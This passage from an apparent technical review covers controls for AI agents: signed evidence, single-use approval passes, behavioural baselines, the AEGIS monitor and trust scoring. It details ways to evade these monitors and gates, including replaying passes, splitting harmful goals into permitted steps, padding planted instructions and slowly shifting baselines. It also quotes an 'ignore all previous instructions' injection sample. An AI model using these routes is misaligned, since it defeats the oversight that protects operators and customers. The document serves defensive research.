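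None of the signed facts in the published example identifies the build. The test service's statement contains the intent identifier, the result and the coverage, and the rule doesn't compare file hashes. If the agent chooses which build to ask about, it could get a good test result for build 4811 and attach it to an intent to release 4812, and the identifier would still match. The implementation may prevent this in some other way, but a company that adopts the design should put the file's hash in the declared intent and in every statement, and require the hashes to match.

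The published checks also don't mark an identifier as used, so an agent could submit the same package twice before it expires. That could result in an invoice being paid twice, although releasing the same build twice is usually harmless.

Salfeld-Nebgen presents a proof of concept without measurements, so there is no evidence yet of how many bad releases the design would stop or how many good ones it would delay. He expects the overhead to be reasonable for high-stakes actions and possibly too high for routine ones. At the invented company, three statements for each of 10,000 requests come to 30,000 signatures a day, or about one every three seconds, which is very little work for a computer. The overhead becomes serious if each statement requires new work. If the tests take 20 minutes, the test service can't rerun them for every request, so it has to look up an earlier result by the file's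 hash. Its signature will then be newer than the result, which is fine as long as the file is the same.

### A pass for one exact request

*ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) ties approval to one specific request. An approval service reviews a concrete action, including its target and a hash of its content, and signs a pass that is valid once, for that action only. Just before the action takes effect, trusted software rebuilds the action's description from the outgoing data, and the gate compares it with the pass. Any change to the content or target requires a new pass, even one that seems harmless, such as reducing a refund from 40 to 30.

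Each pass contains a random number. When the gate admits a request, it marks the number as used, updates any spending limit and stores a receipt. It does this in one database transaction, so either all three changes happen or none do. If two copies of an agent present the same pass at the same moment, the database handles one first, and the gate rejects the other because the number is already marked as used.

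The approval service can review a request while the request waits for something else. For example, if a report is ready an hour before its publication time, the service can examine it during that hour, leaving only the short final check. Wang compares this to contactless train tickets, which need only a brief exchange at the barrier because other systems do the rest of the work before and after.

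#### Measured speed

In an experiment on Microsoft's Azure cloud, Wang compared approval in advance with approval on the spot across 4,800 file uploads. All succeeded, and the stored files matched the approved content. In the table, the final step starts when a worker process picks up the request and ends when the gate permits it. For 95% of uploads, this step took no longer than the time shown. The whole process runs from the start of the review to a check of the stored file.

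| Workers at once | Final step, approval on the spot | Final step, approval in advance | Whole process on average, on the spot | Whole process on average, in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 ms | 11 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45 ms | 10 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334 ms | 10 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

Approval in advance made the final step faster but the whole process much slower, largely because no request in the experiment was released until its entire batch had been approved. Advance approval therefore saves time only when the request would have waited anyway. It also lengthens the interval between review and action, so the facts have more time to change. A third of a second is trivial in a release that takes minutes, so the deployment agents have little reason to accept older evidence to save time.

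#### What happens without each check

A second experiment is more informative about binding. Wang wrote 73 test scenarios, adapted them to payments, email, deployments and storage, and ran each version five times. The gate should have refused 1,360 of the resulting requests and allowed 100. Every version in the table allowed all 100 legitimate requests, so the versions differ only in their false passes:

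| Checks in use | False passes among 1,360 requests |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| All except the match with the approved action | 140 (10%) |
| All except whether the evidence is still current | 240 (18%) |
| All except receipt evidence | 80 (6%) |
| Only the match with the approved action | 1,200 (88%) |
| Only whether the type of operation and the target are permitted | 1,300 (96%) |

These percentages aren't estimates for real attacks, because the same author wrote the scenarios, the expected answers and the gate, and a different mix of scenarios would give different numbers. The experiment shows that the checks catch different faults. Matching the request exactly is nearly useless alone, because a replayed or expired request also matches exactly.

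### Google's refund agent

*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) applies signatures to a customer service agent that can pay refunds. In its example, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to ignore its instructions, refund $10,000 and run a script that prints the server's environment variables, which often contain passwords. Google's design runs such scripts in an isolated environment without network access, and it controls the refund in two ways.

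The first control requires a signature on every change to the database. For a refund, the agent signs the record with its own key, and the database checks the signature before storing the record. A separate audit later rechecks all the records. If someone with direct access to the database changes a $149 refund to $10,000, the signature no longer matches and the audit raises an alert. The signatures link each change to the agent's signing identity and make later tampering detectable, as Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* explains.

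This signature doesn't stop the attack in the example, because an agent that falls for the customer's message will sign the $10,000 refund, and its signature will be valid. The second control, a gateway with fixed rules, has to block the refund. Saboo and Dong also use signatures for identity and the gateway for business limits.

The published gateway code works only for the demonstration. It searches the customer's message for suspicious phrases, but misses the attack because the list has "ignore previous instructions" and the attack begins "Ignore all previous instructions". The code does block the refund at the database, where it refuses any order change whose text doesn't include "149.00". But this check would allow a refund of $10,149.00, which includes that text, and refuse a correct refund of $134.10 after a 10% restocking fee.

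A real gate should look up the order and compare amounts:

new refund + earlier refunds on this order ≤ amount the customer paid

The figures for earlier refunds and the amount paid have to come from the order system, not from the agent. The order system could serve as one of Salfeld-Nebgen's independent sources by signing both figures for this particular refund.

The demonstration also doesn't prevent replay. Its signature check covers the record and the agent's key, but it has no expiry time and doesn't look for duplicates, so a copy of a valid $149 refund record would also pass the audit. The local version signs and verifies with the same secret key, so anyone who can check a record can also forge one. For production, Google recommends a key pair whose private key stays in secure hardware. This prevents people who can only check records from forging them, but copied records would still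 pass.

### When a source signs a falsehood

Binding a statement to a request doesn't make the statement true. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the gate can verify only that a source signed a statement, and that a compromised source or leaked key defeats the conditions that rely on it.

He also argues that trust is spread across the sources, since no single party supplies the whole basis for a decision. But each source reports a different fact, so adding sources lets the gate check more things without making any one statement more reliable. If the test service falsely reports that the tests passed, the review system and the scanner probably won't detect the error, and the release may go ahead. If each of three sources independently signs a false statement in 1% of cases, the chance that at least one of the three statements is false is about 3%.

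A trustworthy source can also sign misleading evidence. A coding agent that is allowed to edit the tests can delete the ones that fail, or add tests that run a lot of code without checking the results. The test service will then correctly report that all tests passed with 94% coverage. Two approvals mean little if one agent controls both accounts. The scanner may also be compromised, as Trivy was in March 2026. Agents that request releases therefore shouldn't be able to change the tests, approve the code or configure the scanner.

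For the most important facts, the company can require two sources to agree. If two test services each wrongly pass 1% of bad builds and their errors are independent, both will pass only one bad build in 10,000. Errors are rarely that independent in practice, because two services that run the same tests will miss the same bugs. If each service also wrongly fails 1% of good builds, requiring both to pass a build raises the number of legitimate requests refused each day from about 100 to about 199.

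### Between the check and the action

Even a true statement can become false before the agent acts on it. Programmers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. An expiry time limits the interval, and the right length depends on what could change in the meantime. The company might set these limits (the times are invented):

| Statement | What could make it false | Valid for |
|---|---|---|
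| This exact file passed the tests | Almost nothing, since the hash fixes the file | One week |
| Two people approved this change | A reviewer withdraws approval | One hour |
| The file has no known serious vulnerabilities | Someone publishes a new one | One hour |
| No release freeze is in force | A manager declares one | Check again just before release |

Suppose researchers publish a serious flaw in one of the billing program's components once every 30 days on average. If the agent uses a scan result just before it expires, the chance that a new flaw has appeared since the scan is about 3% for a result valid for a day, 0.14% for an hour and 0.01% for five minutes. Beyond a certain point, shorter limits reduce the risk only slightly and make more legitimate requests fail, because slow ones miss the deadline.

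These figures apply to changes that happen by chance. A short limit protects much less against an attacker who can cause the change, because swapping a file after approval takes less than a second. The gate must therefore hash the data that is about to go out, as ZeroGate does, and nothing may alter that data afterwards.

A pass can expire while the gate waits for its turn to write to the database. While testing an earlier version of the gate, Wang found that it read the clock before this wait, so it could accept a pass that had since expired. The corrected gate reads the clock after the wait, and Wang repeated the cloud and fault tests with it.

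#### Matching evidence that is out of date

Wang sets out when an earlier approval is as good as a new review. In simplified form, the claim is:

if the gate admits action a at time t, then a full review of a at time t would also allow it

The claim is that a full review would allow anything the gate allows, though the gate may refuse things that a full review would allow. This claim depends on six conditions. The approval service must have judged correctly. The pass must cover every fact the decision depends on. The software must describe the real outgoing request. The gate's evidence must be current, its remaining checks must be sound, and it must use up the pass in a single step.

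ZeroGate doesn't guarantee that its evidence is current. The gate compares the pass with its own stored copy of the policy and of revoked permissions. If someone revokes a permission elsewhere and the copy isn't updated, the pass and the copy will match even though both are out of date. Two gates in different regions with separate databases could also each accept a copy of the same pass, so the company needs one shared record of used passes. For facts like a release freeze, the gate should check the system that holds the original record.

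#### Making the check part of the action

For some actions, the tool that performs them can make the last check itself. In Wang's experiment, the storage service created a file only if no file with that name existed. Similarly, the company's deployment tool could replace the billing program only if production is still running build 4811. If another agent has released something in the meantime, the request fails and the agent has to start again with new evidence. This closes the gap completely, but only for conditions the tool can check, which don't include whether a reviewer has just withdrawn an approval.

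A release to all servers also takes several minutes, so a condition can change before it finishes. Splitting the release into stages and checking the conditions again before each one limits how far the release can continue after a freeze begins.

### Getting around the gate

An agent that can reach a resource without going through the gate doesn't need any of this evidence. In ZeroGate's experimental setup, for example, the service that writes the files checks that the pass is valid and that a receipt from the gate matches it, but the gate doesn't sign the receipt and the service doesn't look it up in the gate's database. Wang points out that anyone who holds the service's access credential could forge a receipt and so skip the check that a pass has not been used before. Only trusted software holds that credential in the experiment. In production, the gate should sign its receipts and the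 service should verify them, or only the gate should be able to write the files.

Administrators can usually bypass a gate too, because someone has to be able to repair it. Google's audit would detect an administrator who edits a refund record by hand, provided the administrator can't also sign as the agent. However, it would detect the edit only afterwards, when the money may already be gone. For releases, the company can compare the hashes of the programs on its production servers with the gate's receipts and investigate any program without a matching receipt.

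A result can be missing because of a crash rather than a bypass or an attack. In one of Wang's tests, the software crashed after the gate had admitted a request but before the request had any effect, so the pass was used up but no file existed. When the software presented the pass again, the gate rejected it as a replay. The test recovered by resending the original request to the storage service under the existing admission, within the pass's five-minute validity. The company therefore has to record admission and completion separately, and decide in advance how an agent may retry. If a crashed agent requests a new pass for a payment, it may pay twice.

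### Permitted steps towards a harmful aim

If the dishonest customer's agent can't get a $10,000 refund past the gate, it could instead request 68 refunds of $149, each on a different order, for a total of $10,132. Each refund is within the limit for its order and can have its own identifier, fresh evidence and a valid pass. Salfeld-Nebgen admits that his design doesn't stop an agent that divides a harmful goal into individually legitimate steps. Matching each request exactly doesn't stop it either.

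Shared limits help when harm accumulates across actions. In Wang's test, eight processes, each with its own valid pass, competed for a limit of three, and the gate admitted three and refused five. A daily limit of $1,000 per customer would stop the refunds after the sixth, when they total $894. But whoever sets a limit has to foresee what it should count, and an attacker with several customer accounts could stay under the limit on each one.

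Many harmful sequences of actions have no running total to check against a limit. A deployment agent might release a version that writes customers' email addresses to a log, and a week later request log access for an outside contractor. The tests pass, two people approve each change, and both requests have plausible reasons. A rule could forbid this combination, but only if somebody thought of it beforehand. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests adding human review for new or unusual patterns.

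The agent's declared intent may also differ from what its user wanted. With the forty bad orders, the agent could have declared each order accurately and collected statements that the vendor existed and the budget covered the order. If the rule had also required a signed purchase request from the buyer's own system for each order, the instructions in the catalogue wouldn't have been enough to get an order approved.

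*Mandato* (2026) proposes a similar but more general scheme. A signed mandate would specify in advance which tools an agent may use, with which parameters and for how long, and the gate would deny everything else. The system is still being built, and the paper gives a plan for measuring its performance but no results yet. A narrow mandate would limit what a manipulated agent can do, but it has to leave the agent some choices. For example, an agent with a mandate to buy bolts for up to 50,000 rupees could still choose the wrong vendor.

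## Scoring an agent's behaviour

Each of the forty bad orders could have carried valid evidence, and so could each refund that a dishonest customer keeps below the limit. This misuse may show only in what the agent does over time, such as the files it opens, the addresses it contacts and the order in which it calls its tools. A gate can judge this behaviour in two ways.

### Declared limits and learned baselines

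Declared limits are a list, written in advance, of what an agent may do. The list usually covers the files it may open, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may call and the amount of data it may send. Software compares each action with the list and returns yes or no.

With a learned baseline, software learns the agent's normal behaviour from past records. It then gives new behaviour an anomaly score, which the gate compares with a threshold. Nobody has to list the permitted actions, but the score measures only how unusual the behaviour is, and plenty of unusual behaviour is harmless.

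Suppose a deployment agent may read up to 500 customer records a day and normally reads about 20. If it reads 300, it is within its limit but far above its baseline. If it contacts an unapproved address, an allowlist catches that even on the agent's first day, before it has a baseline. The Cloud Security Alliance's framework calls for both fixed rules (allowlists, rate limits and transaction limits) and a behavioural baseline.

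Some systems use a baseline of normal behaviour to restrict what an agent can do. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) proposes a firewall that compiles verified records of harmless tool calls into a map of permitted sequences. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) blocks tool calls that don't fit known legitimate runs. It also tracks whether each argument came from the user's prompt or from something the agent read, and sends ambiguous calls for a second check.

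### Building a baseline from tool calls

A simple baseline needs only a log of which tool the agent called after which:

1. Collect the logs of past sessions and remove any that people know to be harmful.
2. For each tool, count how often each other tool came next.
3. Turn the counts into probabilities.
4. Score a new session by how improbable its steps are.
5. Set the threshold so that few of the past sessions exceed it.

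The result of step 3 is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next call depends only on the current one. *ATLAS* (2026) builds such a chain from 20 recorded runs of an agent that tests computer systems by trying to break into them. Twenty runs are enough to see the main habits, but a harmless habit that occurs in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of being absent from all 20. The baseline would then imply that the agent never does it.

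If N(a) is the number of times that any call followed tool a, N(a, b) the number of times that b followed a, and k the number of tools, an estimate of the probability is

P(b after a) = (N(a, b) + 1) / (N(a) + k)

The added 1 prevents a probability of zero, which would make a single new step infinitely surprising. The anomaly score of a session with n steps from one call to the next is then

score = −(1/n) × [log₂ P(step 1) + log₂ P(step 2) + ... + log₂ P(step n)]

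Each term measures surprise in bits. A step with probability 1/2 contributes 1 bit, and a step with probability 1/1,000 contributes about 10.

In this invented example, the deployment agents have five tools, and the log contains 995 steps from each of the tools shown:

| Step | Count in the log | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch build, then run tests | 899 | 0.900 | 0.15 |
| Run tests, then release to 1% | 799 | 0.800 | 0.32 |
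| Release to 1%, then read error log | 949 | 0.950 | 0.07 |
| Read error log, then release to all | 499 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| Run tests, then release to all | 0 | 0.001 | 9.97 |

A normal release takes the first four steps and scores about 0.39. An agent that fetches the build, runs the tests and releases straight to all servers scores about 5.1, because it skips the trial on 1% of servers.

An attacker can lower the average score by adding ordinary steps. If the agent takes 40 ordinary steps before the forbidden one, the average falls to about 0.62. The gate should therefore also use the score of the most surprising step, which is still 9.97.

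This score doesn't depend on what the agent passes to each tool, so releasing a tampered file scores the same as releasing a good one. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) checks conditions as well as the order of calls. For instance, it derives from past sessions of a clinic's agent the rule that knee or arm pain leads to a referral to orthopaedics. A session that sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist would then count as abnormal, even if the calls were in the usual order.

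*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) converts each session into a point in space and scores it by its squared distance to the nearest of several centres of normal behaviour. Several centres make sense because a routine release and an emergency rollback can both be normal without resembling each other. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that 99% of harmless training sessions stay below. That rate holds only if new harmless sessions resemble the training sessions.

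### AEGIS

Li, Niu and colleagues built AEGIS to enforce declared limits on agents that run on supercomputers (*Attestation is All You Need*, 2026). Many research groups share these machines, and an agent usually inherits all the rights of the person who started it. An attacker who hijacks the agent with planted instructions needs no further access.

#### What it records

Each agent has a profile that covers five areas: data access, network, tools, execution (such as running time and memory) and data flow between projects or agents. An operator can write the profile by hand, start from a template, or have a language model derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's job number so that an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.

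A small program in the operating system's kernel then watches six system calls, which are requests that running software makes to the operating system. These calls open a file, read, write, connect to an address, send data and start a program. Every second, AEGIS sends a central verifier a signed bundle of evidence containing the access log, the data counters and a hash of the agent's process state.

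The verifier compares the bundle with the profile and looks for links between agents. If one agent writes to a path and another reads from it shortly afterwards, the verifier raises an alert for a possible hidden channel. An optional layer searches tool outputs and messages for known attack phrases.

AEGIS has four responses, depending on how serious the violation is:

| Violation | Response |
|---|---|
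| Minor | Reduce the agent's processor time and memory |
| Moderate | Remove its access to shared files |
| Severe | Suspend its job |
| Critical | End the job and revoke its credentials |

All four restrict the agent after it has acted, so AEGIS alone is not a gate. Li and colleagues say that it doesn't prevent the first step of an attack. A gate could use its results by holding each consequential action until the verifier has checked the latest bundle, which would delay each one by about a second. The design also assumes that the kernel hasn't been compromised, which attestation of the machine can partly check.

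#### The attack tests

Li and colleagues staged four kinds of attack, three times each, and AEGIS detected all of them every time:

| Attack | How it works | What AEGIS noticed | Sent before detection (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared files | The agent reads data with hidden instructions | A forbidden path and an unapproved address | 68 bytes |
| Shared machine | Another user's job leaves instructions in a temporary folder | A breach of the network rules | 50 bytes |
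| Compromised tool | A tool returns instructions along with its results | Access to a sensitive file and a breach of the rules on sending data | 519 bytes |
| Cooperating agents | One agent leaves data where another picks it up and sends it out | A forbidden path and the link between the agents | 503 bytes |

With a one-second interval, the median delay was about 500 milliseconds in every case, mostly because the test started the attacks halfway through the interval. The delay was 5 seconds with a 10-second interval and about 50 milliseconds with a 100-millisecond interval. A leak of 68 bytes could expose a whole password but very little of a genome.

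Three successes out of three are also weak evidence. If the trials were independent, a system that detects an attack only 37% of the time would still detect all three 5% of the time. Running the same scripted attack again mainly shows that the result is repeatable.

Li and colleagues also replayed the attacks in a controlled test against four other defences. Inspection of outgoing traffic, auditing of file access and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four attacks. Per-agent analytics, which looks for unusual patterns in one agent at a time, caught none. This is weak evidence against scoring agents separately, because the researchers built their own versions of the other defences and four attacks are too few to rank methods in general.

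In the same controlled test, switching off any one of four specialised checks let exactly one attack through. One of these checks, the search for known attack phrases, is off by default, so the default version would have caught three of the four attacks. Rules about file paths alone caught none.

The tests also omit the case that worries the researchers most, in which an agent leaks data through its permitted, encrypted connection to the company that hosts its model. A hijacked agent that reads only files its task allows, and sends a modest amount of their content over that connection, may break no rule.

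#### No alerts on 42 actions

AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 harmless actions in six workflows, including some that came close to their limits. The true false alarm rate could still be well above zero. If it is p and the actions are independent, the chance of seeing no alert in n actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

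For 42 actions this gives about 7%. At the invented company, 7% of the legitimate requests would be about 700 false alarms a day.

The actions probably aren't independent, because actions in the same workflow share a profile. If that profile omits a folder the task needs, several actions may fail together. If only the six workflows are independent, n is 6, and the bound applies to the share of harmless workflows that raise at least one alert. It then rises to about 39%.

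Li and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out false alarms. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1% would take 299 independent harmless actions without an alert, and showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000. The invented company handles about 30,000 requests in three days, so it could run the limits for a few weeks without enforcing them and count the alerts.

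### What studies of learned detection have measured

Liu and colleagues tested their baseline on a clinic's agent and a procurement agent, with 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal sessions for each. At best, it caught 96.3% of the clinic agent's abnormal sessions, compared with 78% for the same language model without the baseline. The precision and accuracy published for that best result imply about 10 false alarms in 300 harmless test sessions, or 3.3%. In a company's internal attack exercise, the baseline found 132 of 140 sessions in which the testers had disturbed the order of steps. The paper gives no false alarm rate for that exercise.

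*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) trains classifiers on both harmless and attacked sessions, which is easier than learning from harmless ones alone. One collection had 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions. On tasks that were not in the training data, one of the best classifiers caught 92.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.1% of harmless sessions. On a second, more varied collection of about 1,000 sessions, the same method caught 64.3% and wrongly flagged 27.4%. The first result may overstate how well the classifier detects attacks, because all the attacked sessions in that collection came from one AI model while the harmless ones came from eight, and the classifier may have learned something about that model's style.

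Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several detectors on 12,536 artificial sessions. A neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls caught 68.2% of attacks in the test set and wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless sessions. A simpler model, which counts tools and measures features such as session length, caught 77.1% and wrongly flagged 19.2%. The simpler model flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of harmless sessions that resemble attacks, so its false alarm rate at a real company would depend heavily on how much of the agents' harmless work resembles an attack.

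Zhang and colleagues report high detection rates with under 1% false alarms on three benchmarks, but their harmless training sessions came from a different collection than the benchmarks. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations, including this one, and note that its harmless and abnormal test sessions also came from different sources. A detector can then score well partly by recognising which source a session came from.

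*AgentShield* (2026) has the best figures. It offers agents fake tools that no honest task needs, and uses the sessions in which an agent calls one as training examples of hijacking. A classifier trained on these examples, using 30 behavioural features, caught 99.1% of the test attacks with no false alarms in 525 harmless samples. By the formula above, the false alarm rate could still be about 0.6%. The hijacking examples cover only attacks that lead an agent to call a fake tool, and a hijacked agent that uses only its normal tools may behave differently.

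Most of these studies score a session after it has ended, which suits an audit better than a gate. A gate has to decide partway through a session, with less evidence. Zhang and colleagues, however, offer a version that recalculates the score after each step.

### Most flags are false

The share of flags that are right, called precision, depends on the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the base rate:

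precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

Suppose the invented company buys a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. On an average day, the detector flags 0.95 harmful requests and about 100 of the 9,999 legitimate ones, so about 1 in 106 flags is correct.

Catching every harmful request would raise the precision to only 1.0%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%. For half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 legitimate requests.

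None of the measured detectors comes close to that. The next table applies their published rates to the company's 10,000 daily requests, treating each session as one request:

| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flags a day | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 1% | 101 | 0.94% |
| Liu and colleagues, clinic | 96.3% | 3.3% | 334 | 0.29% |
| Abbasi and colleagues, sequence model | 68.2% | 4.5% | 451 | 0.15% |
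| Zavrak, first collection | 92.7% | 7.1% | 711 | 0.13% |
| Zavrak, second collection | 64.3% | 27.4% | 2,740 | 0.02% |

Published evaluations tend to hide this problem. In the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Stefan Axelsson described the same effect in 2000 for systems that detect network break-ins.

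The score is still useful alongside other evidence and for choosing what people should examine first. With the hypothetical detector, an unflagged request has only about a 1 in 198,000 chance of being harmful. The burden of acting on each flag depends on the threshold.

### Why baselines fail

The calculation assumes the two error rates stay constant. In practice they change with the agent's tasks, its underlying model and the attacker's methods.

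#### New tasks and new tools

Abbasi and colleagues found that new tasks did little damage as long as the agent used familiar tools, but new tools did much more. When they hid all the tool names at test time, as if every tool were new, the sequence model's false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, which would mean about 7,400 flags a day at the invented company. The model's advantage over a simpler one was already gone when about half of the tools were hidden.

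In Zavrak, a classifier that used only tool names and other metadata scored an AUROC of 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, but 0.64 on new tasks. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one, and 0.5 is guesswork. The drop on new tasks seems to contradict the finding on tasks, but both results could be explained by whether the tools were familiar. Different tasks in Zavrak's data used different tools, while tasks within each subject area of the other collection shared them.

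Abbasi and colleagues partly fixed this by randomly hiding some tool names during training, so that the model learned to work without them. The false alarm rate then stayed between 5% and 7%, however many names they hid in the test. But this didn't solve the wider problem of making detectors work on another company's data. None of the detectors trained on the artificial sessions did better than chance on a second benchmark, including one that had a nearly perfect score on the first.

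That detector had apparently learned how the data were made. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions but in under 5% of the attacked ones. A company therefore shouldn't expect a vendor's detector to perform as advertised until it has tested the detector on its own agents.

#### Model updates

An agent's habits can also change when its developers replace the underlying model. Suppose a new model runs the tests twice before each release. The old agents never did this, so the step from one test run to the next has a probability of 0.001 and a surprise of 9.97. If the gate uses the most surprising step, it will flag every release from the first day, even though the new habit is harmless and may be an improvement.

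How often this happens is unclear. The *AgentShield* classifier was trained on agents built on GPT models and worked nearly as well on agents built on Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, with no false alarms. Broad signs of hijacking may therefore carry over between models better than the exact order of calls does. It is still prudent to run a new model in a test environment and compare its scores with the old model's before relying on the threshold.

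#### Slow shifts and poisoned baselines

Retraining the baseline keeps it up to date but also lets an attacker move it. Suppose the baseline is retrained monthly, and the gate flags an agent if it reads over 20% more customer records a day than in the previous month. An attacker who controls the agent could raise its daily reads by 15% each month, from 100 records to about 535 after a year, without triggering a flag.

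A baseline can absorb harmful behaviour even if nobody poisons it, meaning deliberately feeds it bad examples. Thirty days of the invented company's logs contain about 30 harmful requests, and any that nobody noticed will count as normal in the next training run. The method of Liu and colleagues is especially vulnerable because new data can add relationships between tools but never remove them. A bad session in the training data could therefore permit the same sequence indefinitely.

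The company can limit retraining to sessions that someone has checked, but checking 10,000 requests a day is impossible, and a sample will miss most of the harmful ones. It can also keep old baselines and compare this month with the same month last year. That would reveal the rise from 100 records to 535 at once, but it would also cause more false alarms about legitimate changes. The simplest protection against a slow shift is a fixed cap that only a person can raise.

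#### Harmful actions that look ordinary

An anomaly score has little to measure when a harmful action resembles normal work. In Zavrak's tests, a neural network caught 87% of attacks that changed both what the agent sent to its tools and what came back, but only 37% of those that changed just what the agent sent, such as a file path. The forty bad orders would probably have looked ordinary too, since placing orders was the agent's job.

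Attackers can also change what a detector measures. In the artificial sessions, attacked runs tended to have short tool outputs, and the detectors relied on this. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted text, the simpler model's detection rate fell from 77% to 3% and the sequence model's fell to zero. They did not test whether an agent would still obey the longer text, but an attacker can try different versions until one works.

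A monitor can also compare an action with the user's request instead of past behaviour. AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, has a language model read the request and the agent's actions so far, then judge whether the agent's latest step serves some other aim. It needs no baseline of past behaviour, and unlike the trained detectors, it worked on both benchmarks that Abbasi and colleagues used. It still raised many false alarms. With one language model it flagged 17% of harmless sessions on the second benchmark, and with another it flagged 4% there but 31% on the first.

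### The price of declared limits

Declared limits avoid several of these failures and need no training period. A model update doesn't change the list of approved addresses, and an agent can't widen its limits by gradually changing its behaviour. Padding a planted instruction with extra text doesn't help an attacker if the resulting action is forbidden.

Someone has to write the limits, though, and keep them correct. Li and colleagues admit that AEGIS is only as reliable as the profile, because an action that the profile's writer forgot to restrict does not count as a violation. Templates and language models can draft a profile, but Li and colleagues recommend that people review it where security matters. If the invented company had 40 kinds of agent task, and each profile took two hours to write and half an hour a month to update, the company would need 80 hours of work at the start and 20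 hours a month after that.

A limit high enough for busy days also gives an attacker room to act. A hijacked agent that is allowed to read 500 records a day could copy 480 without exceeding its limit. A limit of 50 would reduce the loss but block legitimate work more often. If engineers raise a limit after every complaint and never lower it, they gradually weaken the protection it provides.

The loss of useful work can be small if the agent learns why a request failed. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks tool calls against formal rules, reports that agents completed 72.7% of benchmark tasks without a guard. They completed 70.9% when the guard explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance, and 68.9% when it refused without explanation. The change varied by model, from a gain of 4.4 percentage points to a loss of 6.5. None of the 1,702 calls that the guard stopped took effect.

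*LEANGUARD* also has trouble with tools whose effect it cannot determine in advance, such as a command line. A command can read a file, delete a database or contact another computer, so knowing that an agent may use the command line does little to predict what will happen. For these tools, limits on files and network addresses are more useful than limits on tool names, because AEGIS and similar systems can observe what a command does however it is written. If a single wrong command could do lasting damage, the company should replace the command line with a few narrow tools, such as one that can only restart the billing program.

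## Combining signals into one decision

When a deployment agent asks to release build 4812, the gate may have a signature, a provenance record, an attestation result and a behaviour score. It has to produce one decision even if these signals disagree.

### The weighted sum and its fault

The usual way to compute a trust score is a weighted sum. Each signal gets a score s between 0 and 1 and a weight w, and the weights add up to 1:

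trust score = w(1) × s(1) + w(2) × s(2) + ... + w(n) × s(n)

The gate allows the request if the trust score reaches a threshold, as in NIST's score-based algorithms. The method is fast, and anyone can see how much each signal contributed. But suppose the signature on build 4812 is invalid and everything else is perfect (the weights are invented):

| Signal | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
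| Signature | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Attestation | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Provenance | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Behaviour | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Trust score | | | 0.7 |

If the threshold is 0.65, the gate releases the file, even though neither an unaltered machine nor normal behaviour shows that the right key holder approved these bytes. Bradatsch, Miroshkin and colleagues (2023) call this trust compensation in *Zero Trust Score-based Network-level Access Control in Enterprise Networks*, and give the example of a high device score offsetting an untrustworthy user.

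Raising the threshold seems to fix the problem. If one signal fails and all the others get full marks, the trust score is 1 − w, where w is the weight of the failed signal. A failure therefore always blocks the request only if

threshold > 1 − w

At a threshold of 0.75, an invalid signature blocks the release, while a behaviour score of zero doesn't block it by itself. This is roughly what the company wants, but it depends on the exact weights, and adding a check can weaken the gate. Suppose the company adds a fifth signal with a weight of 0.2 and shrinks the other weights by a fifth to make room. The signature's weight falls to 0.24, so a file with an invalid signature can now score 0.76 and pass.

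*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) tested how often a weighted sum gives the same decisions as a rule requiring every check to pass. Its sum counts failures, so a high total means refusal. Of 114 combinations of weights and thresholds, 30 matched the rule in all 174 test cases, and a published example configuration was not one of those 30. The sum is certain to match only if the refusal threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, which is the same condition as above with the scale reversed. The paper cautions that the 30-in-114 share depends on the combinations tested, so it doesn't show how often real gates have this fault.

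### Required checks before any score

The remedy is to take every signal whose failure should block the action out of the sum:

1. List the required checks for this action. For a release to all servers, these could be the signature, the provenance record and the attestation result.
2. Deny the request if any of them fails or is missing, and follow the outage rule if one is unavailable.
3. Compute a score only for requests that pass, using signals that can reasonably offset each other, such as behaviour, time of day and the size of the change.
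4. Use the score to choose between allowing the action, narrowing the agent's rights, asking for approval and quarantining the action.

*One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) also accepts weighted sums for choosing among options that already meet every hard requirement, but rejects them for controls that are supposed to have a veto.

*Agentic-ZTA* (2026) follows this order with a set of software agents that evaluate access requests. A denial from any core agent rejects the request. Otherwise, the system averages the scores of all the agents that responded, weighted by their stated confidence, and compares the result with a threshold for that part of the network. However, the printed algorithm ignores core agents that don't respond, unless none of them do, in which case it denies the request. If the core agent that checks signatures crashes and the others approve, the request can still be approved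 without a signature check. The gate therefore needs a list of the checks that must return a result.

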